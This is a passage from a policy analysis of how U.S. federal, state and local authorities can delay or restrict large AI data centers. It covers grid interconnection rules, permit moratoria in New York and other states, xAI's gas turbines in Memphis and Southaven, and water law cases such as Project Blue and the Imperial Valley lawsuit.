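On October 23, 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider federal rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. FERC had historically overseen the connection of power plants but left the connection of customers to utilities and states. The Energy Department's proposal would have standardized study deposits, allowed joint studies of data centers and new power plants, and charged each new load the full cost of the grid upgrades it required. States would have kept control over retail prices and power plant siting but lost much of their say over how, and probably how soon, a large data center connects to a transmission line.

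State regulators objected, and on June 18, 2026, FERC declined to claim this new authority. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or revise their rules on transmission service for sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect above 69 kilovolts. FERC said that studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days, and that the buyer of transmission service for a data center, often the utility, should guarantee a minimum payment toward grid costs. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the orders left states free to choose power plants, decide where customers connect and regulate retail sales.

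The arrangement may not last. FERC's orders do not bind the utilities in the Southeast and much of the West that don't belong to a regional grid operator. But the agency kept its original docket open and could still write rules for them. Commissioner David LaCerte also warned that FERC had not used its full authority over transmission and that "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced".

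In August 2026, PJM proposed that, from June 2027, new data centers of 50 megawatts or more lose power first in a shortage unless they had brought their own new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, partly because it intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC wrote that the proposal would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). The ruling strengthens the case that a state may require its utilities to cut power to data centers before homes.

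*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes the proposals that the grid operators filed in November. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, new supply and clearer costs. If FERC approves faster studies, utilities will find it harder to delay a project by studying it slowly. States will still control most approvals for new lines and plants, and those approvals often take longer than the study.

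### Generators at the site

A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate its own electricity. FERC has little authority over a campus with no grid connection, because the power neither crosses state lines nor goes to a wholesale buyer. The state could regulate the generators, but many of its usual tools work through a utility. In Texas, a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though it might still have to register with the state commission, as the American Public Power Association notes. To keep control over such sites, a state would need a law that covers the generators themselves, such as a certificate requirement for large private power plants. Some states have instead loosened their control, as Utah did in 2025 when it passed a law letting customers with at least 100 megawatts of new demand buy from a supplier other than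 the local utility.

Most developers still want a grid connection because generators break down and need maintenance, and that connection gives regulators back some of their influence. Under Senate Bill 6, a new large customer must get approval before drawing power directly from an existing Texas plant, and regulators can attach conditions. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has adopted a rule to implement this requirement. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that the site cut its demand quickly in grid emergencies.

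In the PJM region, FERC regulates part of the arrangements under which power plants directly supply data centers. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* reports that in December 2025 FERC rejected arguments that these arrangements were purely a state matter, because it has exclusive authority over connecting power plants to the interstate grid. FERC also found that large customers should not be able to avoid grid charges by subtracting their own generation from their demand. Its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) continued the case in June, and The National Law Review suggests it could become a model for other regions.

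On-site power limits how much a state can charge data centers for grid power. If grid power costs much more than running gas turbines at the site, a developer can buy turbines. It may still need a state air permit, and manufacturers of the largest turbines have backlogs of several years. Smaller engines and fuel cells arrive sooner but often cost more to run. A developer might accept that cost to open a year earlier, so on-site power also weakens a state's control over timing.

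### What would it cost a developer to pay double?

A 1-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the annual bill would be about $526 million. Many industrial customers pay a higher rate, and the campus would not always run at full power, but the figure is close enough for a comparison. Doubling the price would add about $526 million a year.

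Chips and buildings cost far more than electricity. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the lower total, spreading Nvidia's $35 billion over five years and the other $15 billion over 15 years gives a cost of about $8 billion a year before interest. Electricity adds around 7 percent to that, and doubling its price would raise the combined yearly cost from about $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion. If chips last longer than five years, electricity's share rises but stays small.

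Other charges also look small beside these sums. The fee that Texas dropped would have added a tenth of 1 percent to the $50 billion construction cost. Meeting new Texas standards for keeping data centers connected during grid disturbances would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, according to an industry representative cited in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. For a 1-gigawatt campus, that is up to $1 billion, or 2 percent of the construction cost. In PJM's latest auction for future generating capacity, the capped price of $325 per megawatt-day comes to roughly $119 million a year for the same campus. A simulation that Gayed cites put the price without the cap at about $555, or $202 million a year.

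A very large charge could still drive a project away, especially if a neighboring state charged much less. But a state commission must usually tie rates to the cost of service, so it would struggle to justify doubling a customer's bill to discourage AI. A legislature could try a special tax instead, but that would raise other legal questions.

### What would a year's delay cost?

The cost of a delay depends on when it comes. If the chips are already installed but cannot run for a year, the developer loses a year of their useful life, worth about $8 billion on the estimate above. That equals the cost of 15 years of doubled electricity prices. A 24-day delay would cost about as much as one year of doubled prices.

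A delay before the developer orders its chips costs much less, because the developer can spend the money later or somewhere else. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the cloud company Oracle about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt each year. After annual costs per gigawatt of $8 billion for equipment and buildings, $0.5 billion for electricity and perhaps $3.5 billion in interest, the owner might earn a little over $1 billion. A one-year delay at this stage would cost the owner about that profit, which is as much as two years of doubled electricity prices would add to its bills. A frontier developer might lose far more from the delay, since it could fall behind its rivals, but there is no reliable estimate of that loss.

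A state therefore gains more leverage from delaying power than from raising its price, but that leverage is greatest once the campus is built, when the state has the fewest lawful ways to use it. The longest waits usually come earlier, while utilities study the request and regulators consider new lines and plants, and before most of the campus's chips have arrived. After the developer has built the campus and signed a contract, the utility must generally supply power on the agreed terms, and a state would need a strong reason, such as a threat to the grid, to stop it.

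The Texas pause came at the early stage. Even before the audit, ERCOT had not expected a final transmission plan for Batch Zero until the fall of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). A delay of a few months therefore probably left little equipment idle. Power shortages make other delays harder to avoid. In July 2026 PJM's capacity auction fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability target for 2028–29, and only about half a gigawatt came from new plants and upgrades. In October Google signed a 20-year deal for 890 megawatts of added output at existing nuclear plants, but the last of it may not arrive until the end of 2032.

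A state can also use the wait for a grid connection to get information from developers. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that the Texas audit required developers to disclose their tax breaks, power and water needs, and ownership. Developers that did not comply would lose their chance to connect to the grid. Texas could demand this information without raising the price of electricity, though it asked about the data centers and not the AI models inside them.

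## What can zoning, permits and moratoria stop?

A county can usually block a data center that needs new zoning, and a state can freeze permits for new data centers, as New York has done. Counties and states have much less power over a campus that already has its approvals. Permit rules restrain a developer only if officials enforce them. In Mississippi, xAI ran gas turbines for months without air permits because the state's regulator said the company didn't need any.

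### Approvals before construction

| Approval | Who decides | When a refusal can stand | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City or county council | If it reasonably serves the public welfare | Several months to over a year |
| Conditional use permit | Local board or council | If evidence shows the project fails the standards in the zoning code | A few months |
| State environmental review | Usually the agency or town that issues the main permit | In the stricter states, if the project would do serious harm that it could avoid | A few months, or more than a year for a full study |
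| Air permit | State or local air agency | If the plant lacks required controls or would break air quality limits | Months for backup generators, often a year for a large gas plant |

Many zoning codes already allow data centers on industrial land. A developer there may not need a council vote, because local staff must approve any plan that meets the code. Elsewhere the code may require a conditional use permit, which a board grants or refuses after a public hearing. The board must apply its written standards on matters such as noise, traffic and height. A court would probably overturn a refusal based only on residents' dislike of AI.

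Local officials have more discretion when the land needs rezoning, because courts in most states treat rezoning as a legislative choice and rarely force a council to make it. Opponents can also challenge a rezoning. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a huge data center development in Prince William County because the county had not given proper public notice.

Fewer than half the states require a broad environmental review of private projects. New York and California have two of the strictest laws. Agencies there must study a project's effects before they approve it, and they can demand changes or refuse a permit. The review delays more projects than it stops, partly because opponents can sue over anything the study leaves out.

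The federal Clean Air Act governs air permits, but state and local agencies issue most of them under plans that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. A data center that draws power from the grid usually needs an air permit only for its backup generators, and its owner can often avoid the strictest review by agreeing to limit how many hours they run. Permitting is harder for a campus with its own gas plant. If the turbines could emit more than 250 tons of a major pollutant a year, the developer generally needs a permit before starting construction, and the agency has a year to decide once the application is complete.

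States can add their own grounds for refusing permits. In 2022 New York refused to renew the air permit of Greenidge, a gas plant that powers a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake, because its emissions conflicted with the state's climate law. The plant kept running while its owner fought the decision.

### New York's permit freeze

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for one year from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers and add labor protections.

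The pause would not affect projects already under construction, permit renewals, or approvals from other state, local or federal bodies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. The bill gives the department 18 months to report on the industry, so the pause could end six months before the department finishes the study meant to inform the next rules.

On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide pause on data center permits. She neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer. One of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

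The order covers data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the department must hold every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand such a center, unless it declared the application complete before July 14. State law generally gives the department 45 to 90 days to decide once an application is complete, which may be why Hochul exempted those projects.

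The order exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including those of Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutes. A university could therefore train a large model in a new building that a company could not get permits for.

Local permits can also go ahead, as can routine state approvals that officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria. The frozen permits can include those for wetlands, air, water and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Some developers may be able to avoid the freeze. If the 100-megawatt training cluster described earlier used grid power, avoided wetlands and kept its generators' emissions low, it might need only routine registrations and general permits, which the order does not freeze.

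Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no end date. The pause continues until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of how data centers affect energy, water, air and noise. In a related proceeding, the department's staff has until February 12, 2027, to propose rules for connecting large customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). Neither is a deadline for the study. Hochul or a later governor could also end the pause by revoking the order.

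It is hard to tell how much development New York's order has stopped. The order cites almost 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, but many of these may be speculative. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the total at $10 billion, which would pay for a fifth of a gigawatt at Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. More than 130 data centers already operate in New York, and the order lets them continue.

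The bill was still not law on December 2, when its supporters rallied for Hochul's signature (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). The law firm Hodgson Russ had predicted in July that she would probably veto it by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argued that the November election results strengthened the case for it (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer*, 2026).

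The choice between the two thresholds matters little for frontier AI, because the data centers that the bill would also cover, those between 20 and 50 megawatts, are too small for the largest training runs. If the bill replaced the open-ended order, its fixed one-year limit could even help frontier developers.

### Maine, Virginia and Pennsylvania

Maine nearly acted first. In April 2026 its legislature passed a freeze on new approvals for data centers above 20 megawatts. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that the freeze would have lasted 18 months, while a new council recommended rules. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one data center that already had approval. She said she would otherwise have signed it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. New York's bill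 and order avoid much of this objection because both protect some projects already under way.

Virginia matters more to the industry because it is the world's largest data center market. In early 2026, its legislators defeated a bill that would have paused final local approvals until the grid connection backlog cleared, or until July 2028 at the latest, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026). They will debate several new proposals in January 2027. The best known, Senate Bill 843, would block building permits for data centers statewide from July 2027 to July 2030, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

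Senate Bill 843 would be much harder to avoid than New York's order. It would bind local governments, the environmental agency and the state's utility regulator, and would also stop power lines and on-site generators that serve only data centers. But developers would have the first half of 2027 to get approvals before the pause began. Most states protect a project from later changes in the law once its owner has a valid permit and has spent heavily on construction, and Virginia protects some projects even earlier. A pause announced months ahead could therefore cause a rush of applications.

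Most other statewide proposals have failed or stalled. According to *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026), legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July 2026, but only those in Maine and New York had passed both chambers. Bills in Georgia, Oklahoma, South Dakota and New Hampshire died. A Vermont bill would pause "AI data centers" above 100 megawatts until July 2030, but most of the other bills apply to data centers of any kind.

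Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, tracked hundreds of data center bills and found that state proposals almost never mention the harms of AI itself, even though those harms motivate some of the activists. In Congress, by contrast, a proposed national moratorium would last until federal AI safety laws were in place. Bernard counted 47 state measures adopted in the 2026 sessions, 16 of which put new regulations on data centers.

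Pennsylvania imposed conditions on data center development rather than pausing it. In the summer of 2026, the state adopted a reporting law for data centers, and its governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an executive order. According to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), the state's new rules require developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state issues permits.

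The consent rule could stop more projects than the payments could. A frontier developer can afford its own power plant. It can also offer a town money for roads or schools, but the town can still refuse, and local officials may do so for reasons that a state permitting agency could not use. The rule will not stop a data center that the town wants.

### Local moratoria

Local governments have done far more than states to pause data center construction. By August 2026, more than 100 had adopted bans or other restrictions, according to McGuireWoods. That count includes both short pauses and permanent bans, so the number of true moratoria is lower. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most states had at least one city or county with a pause. Most of these pauses were meant to give officials time to write development standards.

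Several places in the Midwest adopted one-year pauses on new data centers, while a Maryland county chose two years. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban. A pause in a rural county with cheap land and a large power line matters more to a frontier developer than a ban in Monterey Park, a dense suburb of Los Angeles that has no room for a gigawatt campus.

State law usually limits how long a local pause can last. California, for example, lets a city adopt an urgent moratorium without the normal hearings, but only for two years in total. Federal constitutional law is more permissive. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners, though it said a pause of more than a year might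 deserve special skepticism.

Local moratoria are stronger than their small number makes them look, because they tend to appear where developers want to build. The United States has almost 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 100 restrictions affect a fraction of 1 percent of them, but few places have enough land, power and fiber-optic cable for a very large campus. A local pause can hold up a particular project for a year, and Aton notes that companies find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments than a few statehouses.

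### The $64 billion and $156 billion totals

Two figures for the effect of local opposition circulate widely. McGuireWoods says local governments have blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects, while The Regulatory Review gives $156 billion for 2025 alone. Neither explains where its figure comes from.

The $64 billion and $156 billion totals both appear to come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its first report found that $64 billion in projects were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. McGuireWoods prints that figure beside its August 2026 count of local restrictions, but the figure is older than most of those restrictions. Data Center Watch later found another $98 billion for roughly the second quarter of 2025, which makes $156 billion for the whole year plausible. The two totals overlap in early 2025, so they can't be added together.

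The first report also separated blocked projects from delayed ones. Local opposition had blocked about $18 billion in projects and delayed about $46 billion, so blocked projects made up only 28 percent of the total. A delayed project may open a few months late, and the developer of a blocked one may build in the next county. No comparable split is available for the $156 billion, and that larger total is weak evidence of how many data centers opponents have stopped for good.

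Data Center Watch adds up the investment that developers announce, using public sources such as news reports and local filings. This can overstate the effect of local opposition, because developers often announce more than they spend, and a project that faces protests may fail for lack of power or financing. But the method also misses projects without a published price and places that developers avoid because they expect opposition. The totals cover data centers of every kind, so they can't show how much frontier AI capacity local opposition has delayed.

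### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models in Memphis, Tennessee. When it opened its Colossus data center there in 2024, the grid could not yet supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Aerial images from the spring of 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site, and none had an air permit. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary engines that stay in one place for less than a year.

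The Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived, and did not order a shutdown. The county's air pollution board dismissed opponents' appeal as moot by 6 votes to 1 that December, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline. xAI began to remove some of the extra turbines as more grid power arrived.

xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It began installing turbines there in August 2025 and had 27 without permits by December. *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*, from Mississippi Free Press, reports that the state's environmental regulator said the turbines needed no permits because they were "temporary-mobile" and would run for less than a year. In January 2026 the EPA issued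 a rule that, according to the timeline, closed the exemption for temporary engines. Thermal images showed unpermitted turbines running almost two weeks later, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the plant.

Meanwhile, state officials were hurrying to approve a permanent plant. On December 22, 2025, a Mississippi official sent the EPA a draft permit and wrote that senior managers wanted it open for public comment by January 15, according to emails quoted in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit* (2026). The state permit board approved 41 turbines on March 10, only 11 weeks after that email. Opponents represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed the permit in April.

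The NAACP also sued xAI in federal court on April 14, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it after 60 days' notice. In May it asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). In June the Justice Department and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, sided with xAI. The March permit covers only 41 turbines, but the number in Southaven had grown from 18 to 57 by June, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

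The NAACP has since won two rulings. On October 20 the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the suit, and on October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss it. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post that quotes CNBC's report. That holding seriously weakens the state's reason for not requiring permits, but Brown did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. Earthjustice's list of developments in the case through October 30 includes no order to shut down the turbines.

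Fines may not deter a company in xAI's position either. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) reports that the NAACP seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, which comes to about $45 million for a full year. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. By the previous section's estimate, a gigawatt campus that sits idle for a year loses about $8 billion. A developer with chips it cannot yet power could rationally start its turbines and risk the fine.

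Mississippi could have done much more to stop the Southaven plant if it had wanted to. Earthjustice estimates that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the usual threshold for the strictest permits. Mississippi could have required a permit before xAI ran its first turbine there, and that alone might have delayed the extra power by months. Tennessee could not have done the same, even though the data center is in Memphis, because a state cannot refuse an air permit for a plant across its border.

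### When states overrule local governments

Cities and counties get their powers from the state, so a state legislature can usually cancel a local ban. The Regulatory Review reports that West Virginia has barred counties and cities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way". Legislators justified the law by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Other states have told local governments to process applications faster or have given them fewer grounds for refusal.

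These laws remove leverage that many residents now use, but the state can still impose conditions. West Virginia, for instance, could still regulate a data center's air emissions. A state that wanted more control over frontier AI might prefer to take siting decisions away from its counties, because it could then set one policy and stop a developer from bargaining with each county separately. So far, though, states have mostly overruled local governments to get more data centers built.

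Some local officials want the projects as much as their states do. In the spring of 2026, the Box Elder County Commission in Utah voted unanimously to advance a data center project on 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan. Residents protested, but the commissioners cited economic and national security benefits.

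## What can water law stop?

Water law can keep a developer from using a particular river, aquifer or city supply. It seldom stops the data center, because the developer can usually switch to cooling that needs very little water. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, refused to take part in one large project. The developer announced such a switch the next month, and the project is now under construction.

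### How data centers use water

A data center carries heat from its chips to the outdoors through a series of fluid loops (Masanet, 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). In a common design, the last loop ends in a cooling tower that sprays warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The alternative is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, blowing outside air over sealed pipes.

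Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but the loop that cools the chips may be sealed while the equipment outdoors still evaporates water. Meta's campus in Indiana has closed-loop liquid cooling and will still require 8 million gallons a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), which apparently describes the same campus without naming it, adds that it needs that much only on the hottest days. A promise of closed loops may not be enough, so a state that wants to save water should ask for dry coolers.

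Dry cooling usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Dry coolers cannot cool water below the outside air temperature, so on hot days the operator may have to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. At the summer peak, evaporative cooling commonly needs 25 to 35 percent less power than dry cooling. Hybrid systems evaporate water only when necessary. In a two-year trial by a federal laboratory, a hybrid system cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 liters per kilowatt-hour without using more energy.

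Newer AI chips weaken this trade-off because they tolerate warmer water. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated cooling systems in 57 cities. If the water entering the racks could be as warm as 49°C (120°F), dry coolers could provide enough cooling almost all year in every climate. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at 45°C, which would be warm enough for dry cooling on about 77 percent of the world's land. Warmer water makes the servers draw somewhat more power, so dry cooling still requires extra energy.

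Power plants use water too, mostly to cool steam, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose it to evaporation. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) cites a federal laboratory's estimate that generating electricity for data centers uses about 12 times as much water as cooling them. A Harvard study of 472 large data centers implies a ratio of about three, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Hydropower may explain part of the gap, since Masanet shows that estimates of its water use can differ twentyfold depending on how analysts count reservoir evaporation.

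Dry cooling can increase this indirect water use by raising electricity demand. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that the power plant may also draw on a different river basin from the data center. If the plant is in another state, the data center's state cannot limit the plant's water use.

### How much would a gigawatt campus use?

Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling takes 0.38 to 2.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, with the highest rates in hot, dry places. A 1-gigawatt site whose chips run at full power all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so cooling it this way would take 3.3 billion to 23 billion liters, or 2,700 to 18,700 acre-feet. An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep and is about 326,000 gallons.

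A developer in California's Imperial Valley compared 880 acre-feet of water a year to the use of a typical 160-acre farm, or 5.5 acre-feet per irrigated acre, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Data center developer sues IID over water service denial*. The table also includes an industry average of 0.84 liters per kilowatt-hour from WaterTechOnline's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*.

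| Cooling at a 1-gigawatt site | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Acre-feet a year | Equivalent irrigated acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, lowest estimate | 0.38 | 2,700 | 490 |
| Industry average, all cooling types | 0.84 | 6,000 | 1,100 |
| Evaporative, highest estimate | 2.63 | 18,700 | 3,400 |
| Closed-loop with dry coolers | Almost 0 | 50–65 | About 10 |

The last row is a rough estimate, scaled up from the Tucson developer's forecast for a campus of about 350 megawatts. Nearly all of the water is for kitchens, bathrooms and similar uses. Filling the loops would take another 4 to 12 acre-feet by Masanet's rule of thumb, but only once every several years.

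The highest estimate is far above what data centers withdraw today. The Pacific Institute (2026) found withdrawals ranging from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day, and the upper figure is about 4,400 acre-feet a year.

Even 18,700 acre-feet is only 0.6 percent of what the Imperial Valley's irrigation district may take from the Colorado River each year. Researchers interviewed in *'No Extra Water'* (Gallagher, 2026) did not blame data centers for Arizona's recent cuts in Colorado River water. But data centers can use a much larger share of a single town's water. Google's accounted for 29 percent of the water used in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021.

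### Which laws allow a refusal?

MultiState notes that states regulate how much water people consume, while the federal Clean Water Act mainly covers pollution. State laws differ in whether they let officials refuse a new user.

| Legal tool | Can it keep out a new user? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Riparian rights (East) | Rarely, unless the state also requires a permit | Buy land on the river and use a reasonable amount |
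| Prior appropriation (West) | Yes, if others have already claimed the water | Buy an existing right |
| Groundwater permit | Yes, if pumping would harm the aquifer or other wells | Pump less, buy a right or move |
| City water contract | Often, if the site is outside the city's service area | Find another source |
| Great Lakes Compact | Yes, for most uses outside the basin | Build inside the basin |
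| Reporting law | No | Disclose its water use |

Under riparian law, anyone who owns land along a river may make reasonable use of its water. Neighbors can sue if that use interferes with their own, but the state has little power to limit it in advance. Many eastern states therefore require permits for large withdrawals.

Under prior appropriation, the first person to put water to use gets the strongest right to it, and the newest users lose their supply first in a drought. A state can refuse a new right on a river that earlier users have fully claimed, but owners can sell the rights they already have. A developer can buy a farm's right and ask the state for permission to use the water for cooling, which the state will usually grant if the change does not harm other users. In practice, the law often makes newcomers buy water rights but does not keep them out.

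A frontier developer could easily afford the water rights. Even at $50,000 an acre-foot, a very high price in most of the West, rights to 18,700 acre-feet would cost $935 million, less than 2 percent of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt campus.

Groundwater rules vary even within a state. Arizona controls pumping strictly around Phoenix and Tucson but much less in many rural areas. In July 2026, Virginia's environmental agency reported that the aquifers east of Richmond could not meet the needs of large data centers (Scott, 2026, *DEQ warns of data center impact on groundwater supply*). That finding would help the agency defend refusing a permit there, but it does not apply to the rest of Virginia.

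City utilities matter most in practice because they supply 97 percent of data centers' water, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Like an electric utility, a water utility must generally serve customers in its service area, but it has much more freedom to refuse a site outside that area.

The Great Lakes Compact, an agreement among eight states that Congress approved in 2008, bans most transfers of water out of the Great Lakes basin, with exceptions for communities near its edge. In 2018 Wisconsin used an exception to let Racine send up to 7 million gallons a day to Mount Pleasant for a Foxconn factory. Microsoft later built a large AI data center in Mount Pleasant. A state acting alone has less freedom to restrict water exports. In *Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982), the Supreme Court treated groundwater as an article of interstate commerce and struck down part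 of Nebraska's limits on exporting it.

Reporting laws do not restrict water use. Minnesota requires data centers to report their estimated water use and its sources, while California's governor vetoed a reporting bill in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026). Of the 47 state measures that Bernard counted, 12 included some data collection or a study. This information can still help later, because officials need water figures for individual sites to judge a permit application or plan new pipes, and many large operators do not publish them.

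### Project Blue

Project Blue is a 290-acre data center campus southeast of Tucson. In June 2025 Pima County agreed to sell the land to its developer, Beale Infrastructure, on condition that Tucson annex the site. The developers promised to pay for enough conservation or new supplies to offset every gallon the campus consumed, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. In August the city council voted unanimously against any involvement, which ruled out city water.

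The vote did not end the land deal. Beale Infrastructure told the county that annexation was a condition of the deal that only Beale could waive, the Arizona Daily Star reported. In September the company announced a closed-loop, air-cooled design that would use no water for industrial cooling after the initial fill. In December state utility regulators approved the project's power agreement 4–1, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025).

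The project may have lost its main tenant because of the change. Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*, citing a trade publication, reports that Amazon withdrew because it found the new cooling "unacceptable". Beale continued the project without Amazon.

The campus still needed some water, and in January 2026 the state approved two wells there with a combined limit of 96.5 acre-feet a year. The applicant first had to show that it had a valid claim to groundwater and would not harm nearby wells. Beale expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The limit would make it hard to return to the old design, because evaporative cooling for 350 megawatts would take roughly 900 acre-feet a year even at the lowest rate in the table.

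Tucson's refusal caused more trouble during construction. In the spring of 2026, the city found a contractor trucking city water to the site to control dust and revoked the contractor's meter. Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another source, and the county threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day over dust. The developer has since drilled the wells and says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

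### The Imperial Valley lawsuit

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a 330-megawatt data center in California's Imperial Valley. It planned to cool the site with treated wastewater, but the cities of El Centro and Imperial declined to supply any, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had promised not to use Colorado River water, but in April 2026 it asked the Imperial Irrigation District, which distributes that water, for 880 acre-feet a year. It offered to stop irrigating farmland to offset the new use.

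The district refused nine days later. TechRadar's *A 330 MW data center wanted to buy a farm* reports that the district relied on a rule against new connections near an existing drinking-water supply, and told the company to ask the City of Imperial. The company sued in June. It argues that the district must serve all land within its boundaries on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, according to KYMA's *Data center developer sues IID for refusing water service in Imperial County*. If the company wins, other developers may find it easier to use farm water for cooling.

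Environmental law has been the greater obstacle for this project. In September a judge overturned the county's approval because officials had wrongly exempted the data center from state environmental review (Suzuki (2026), *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The company won a separate ruling that month, when a court found that the county lacked the evidence of an immediate threat that it needed for an emergency moratorium (Dodd (2026), *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). After these rulings the project was stalled but not abandoned, and it would still need environmental review even if the company won the water case.

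### Can water law stop a determined developer?

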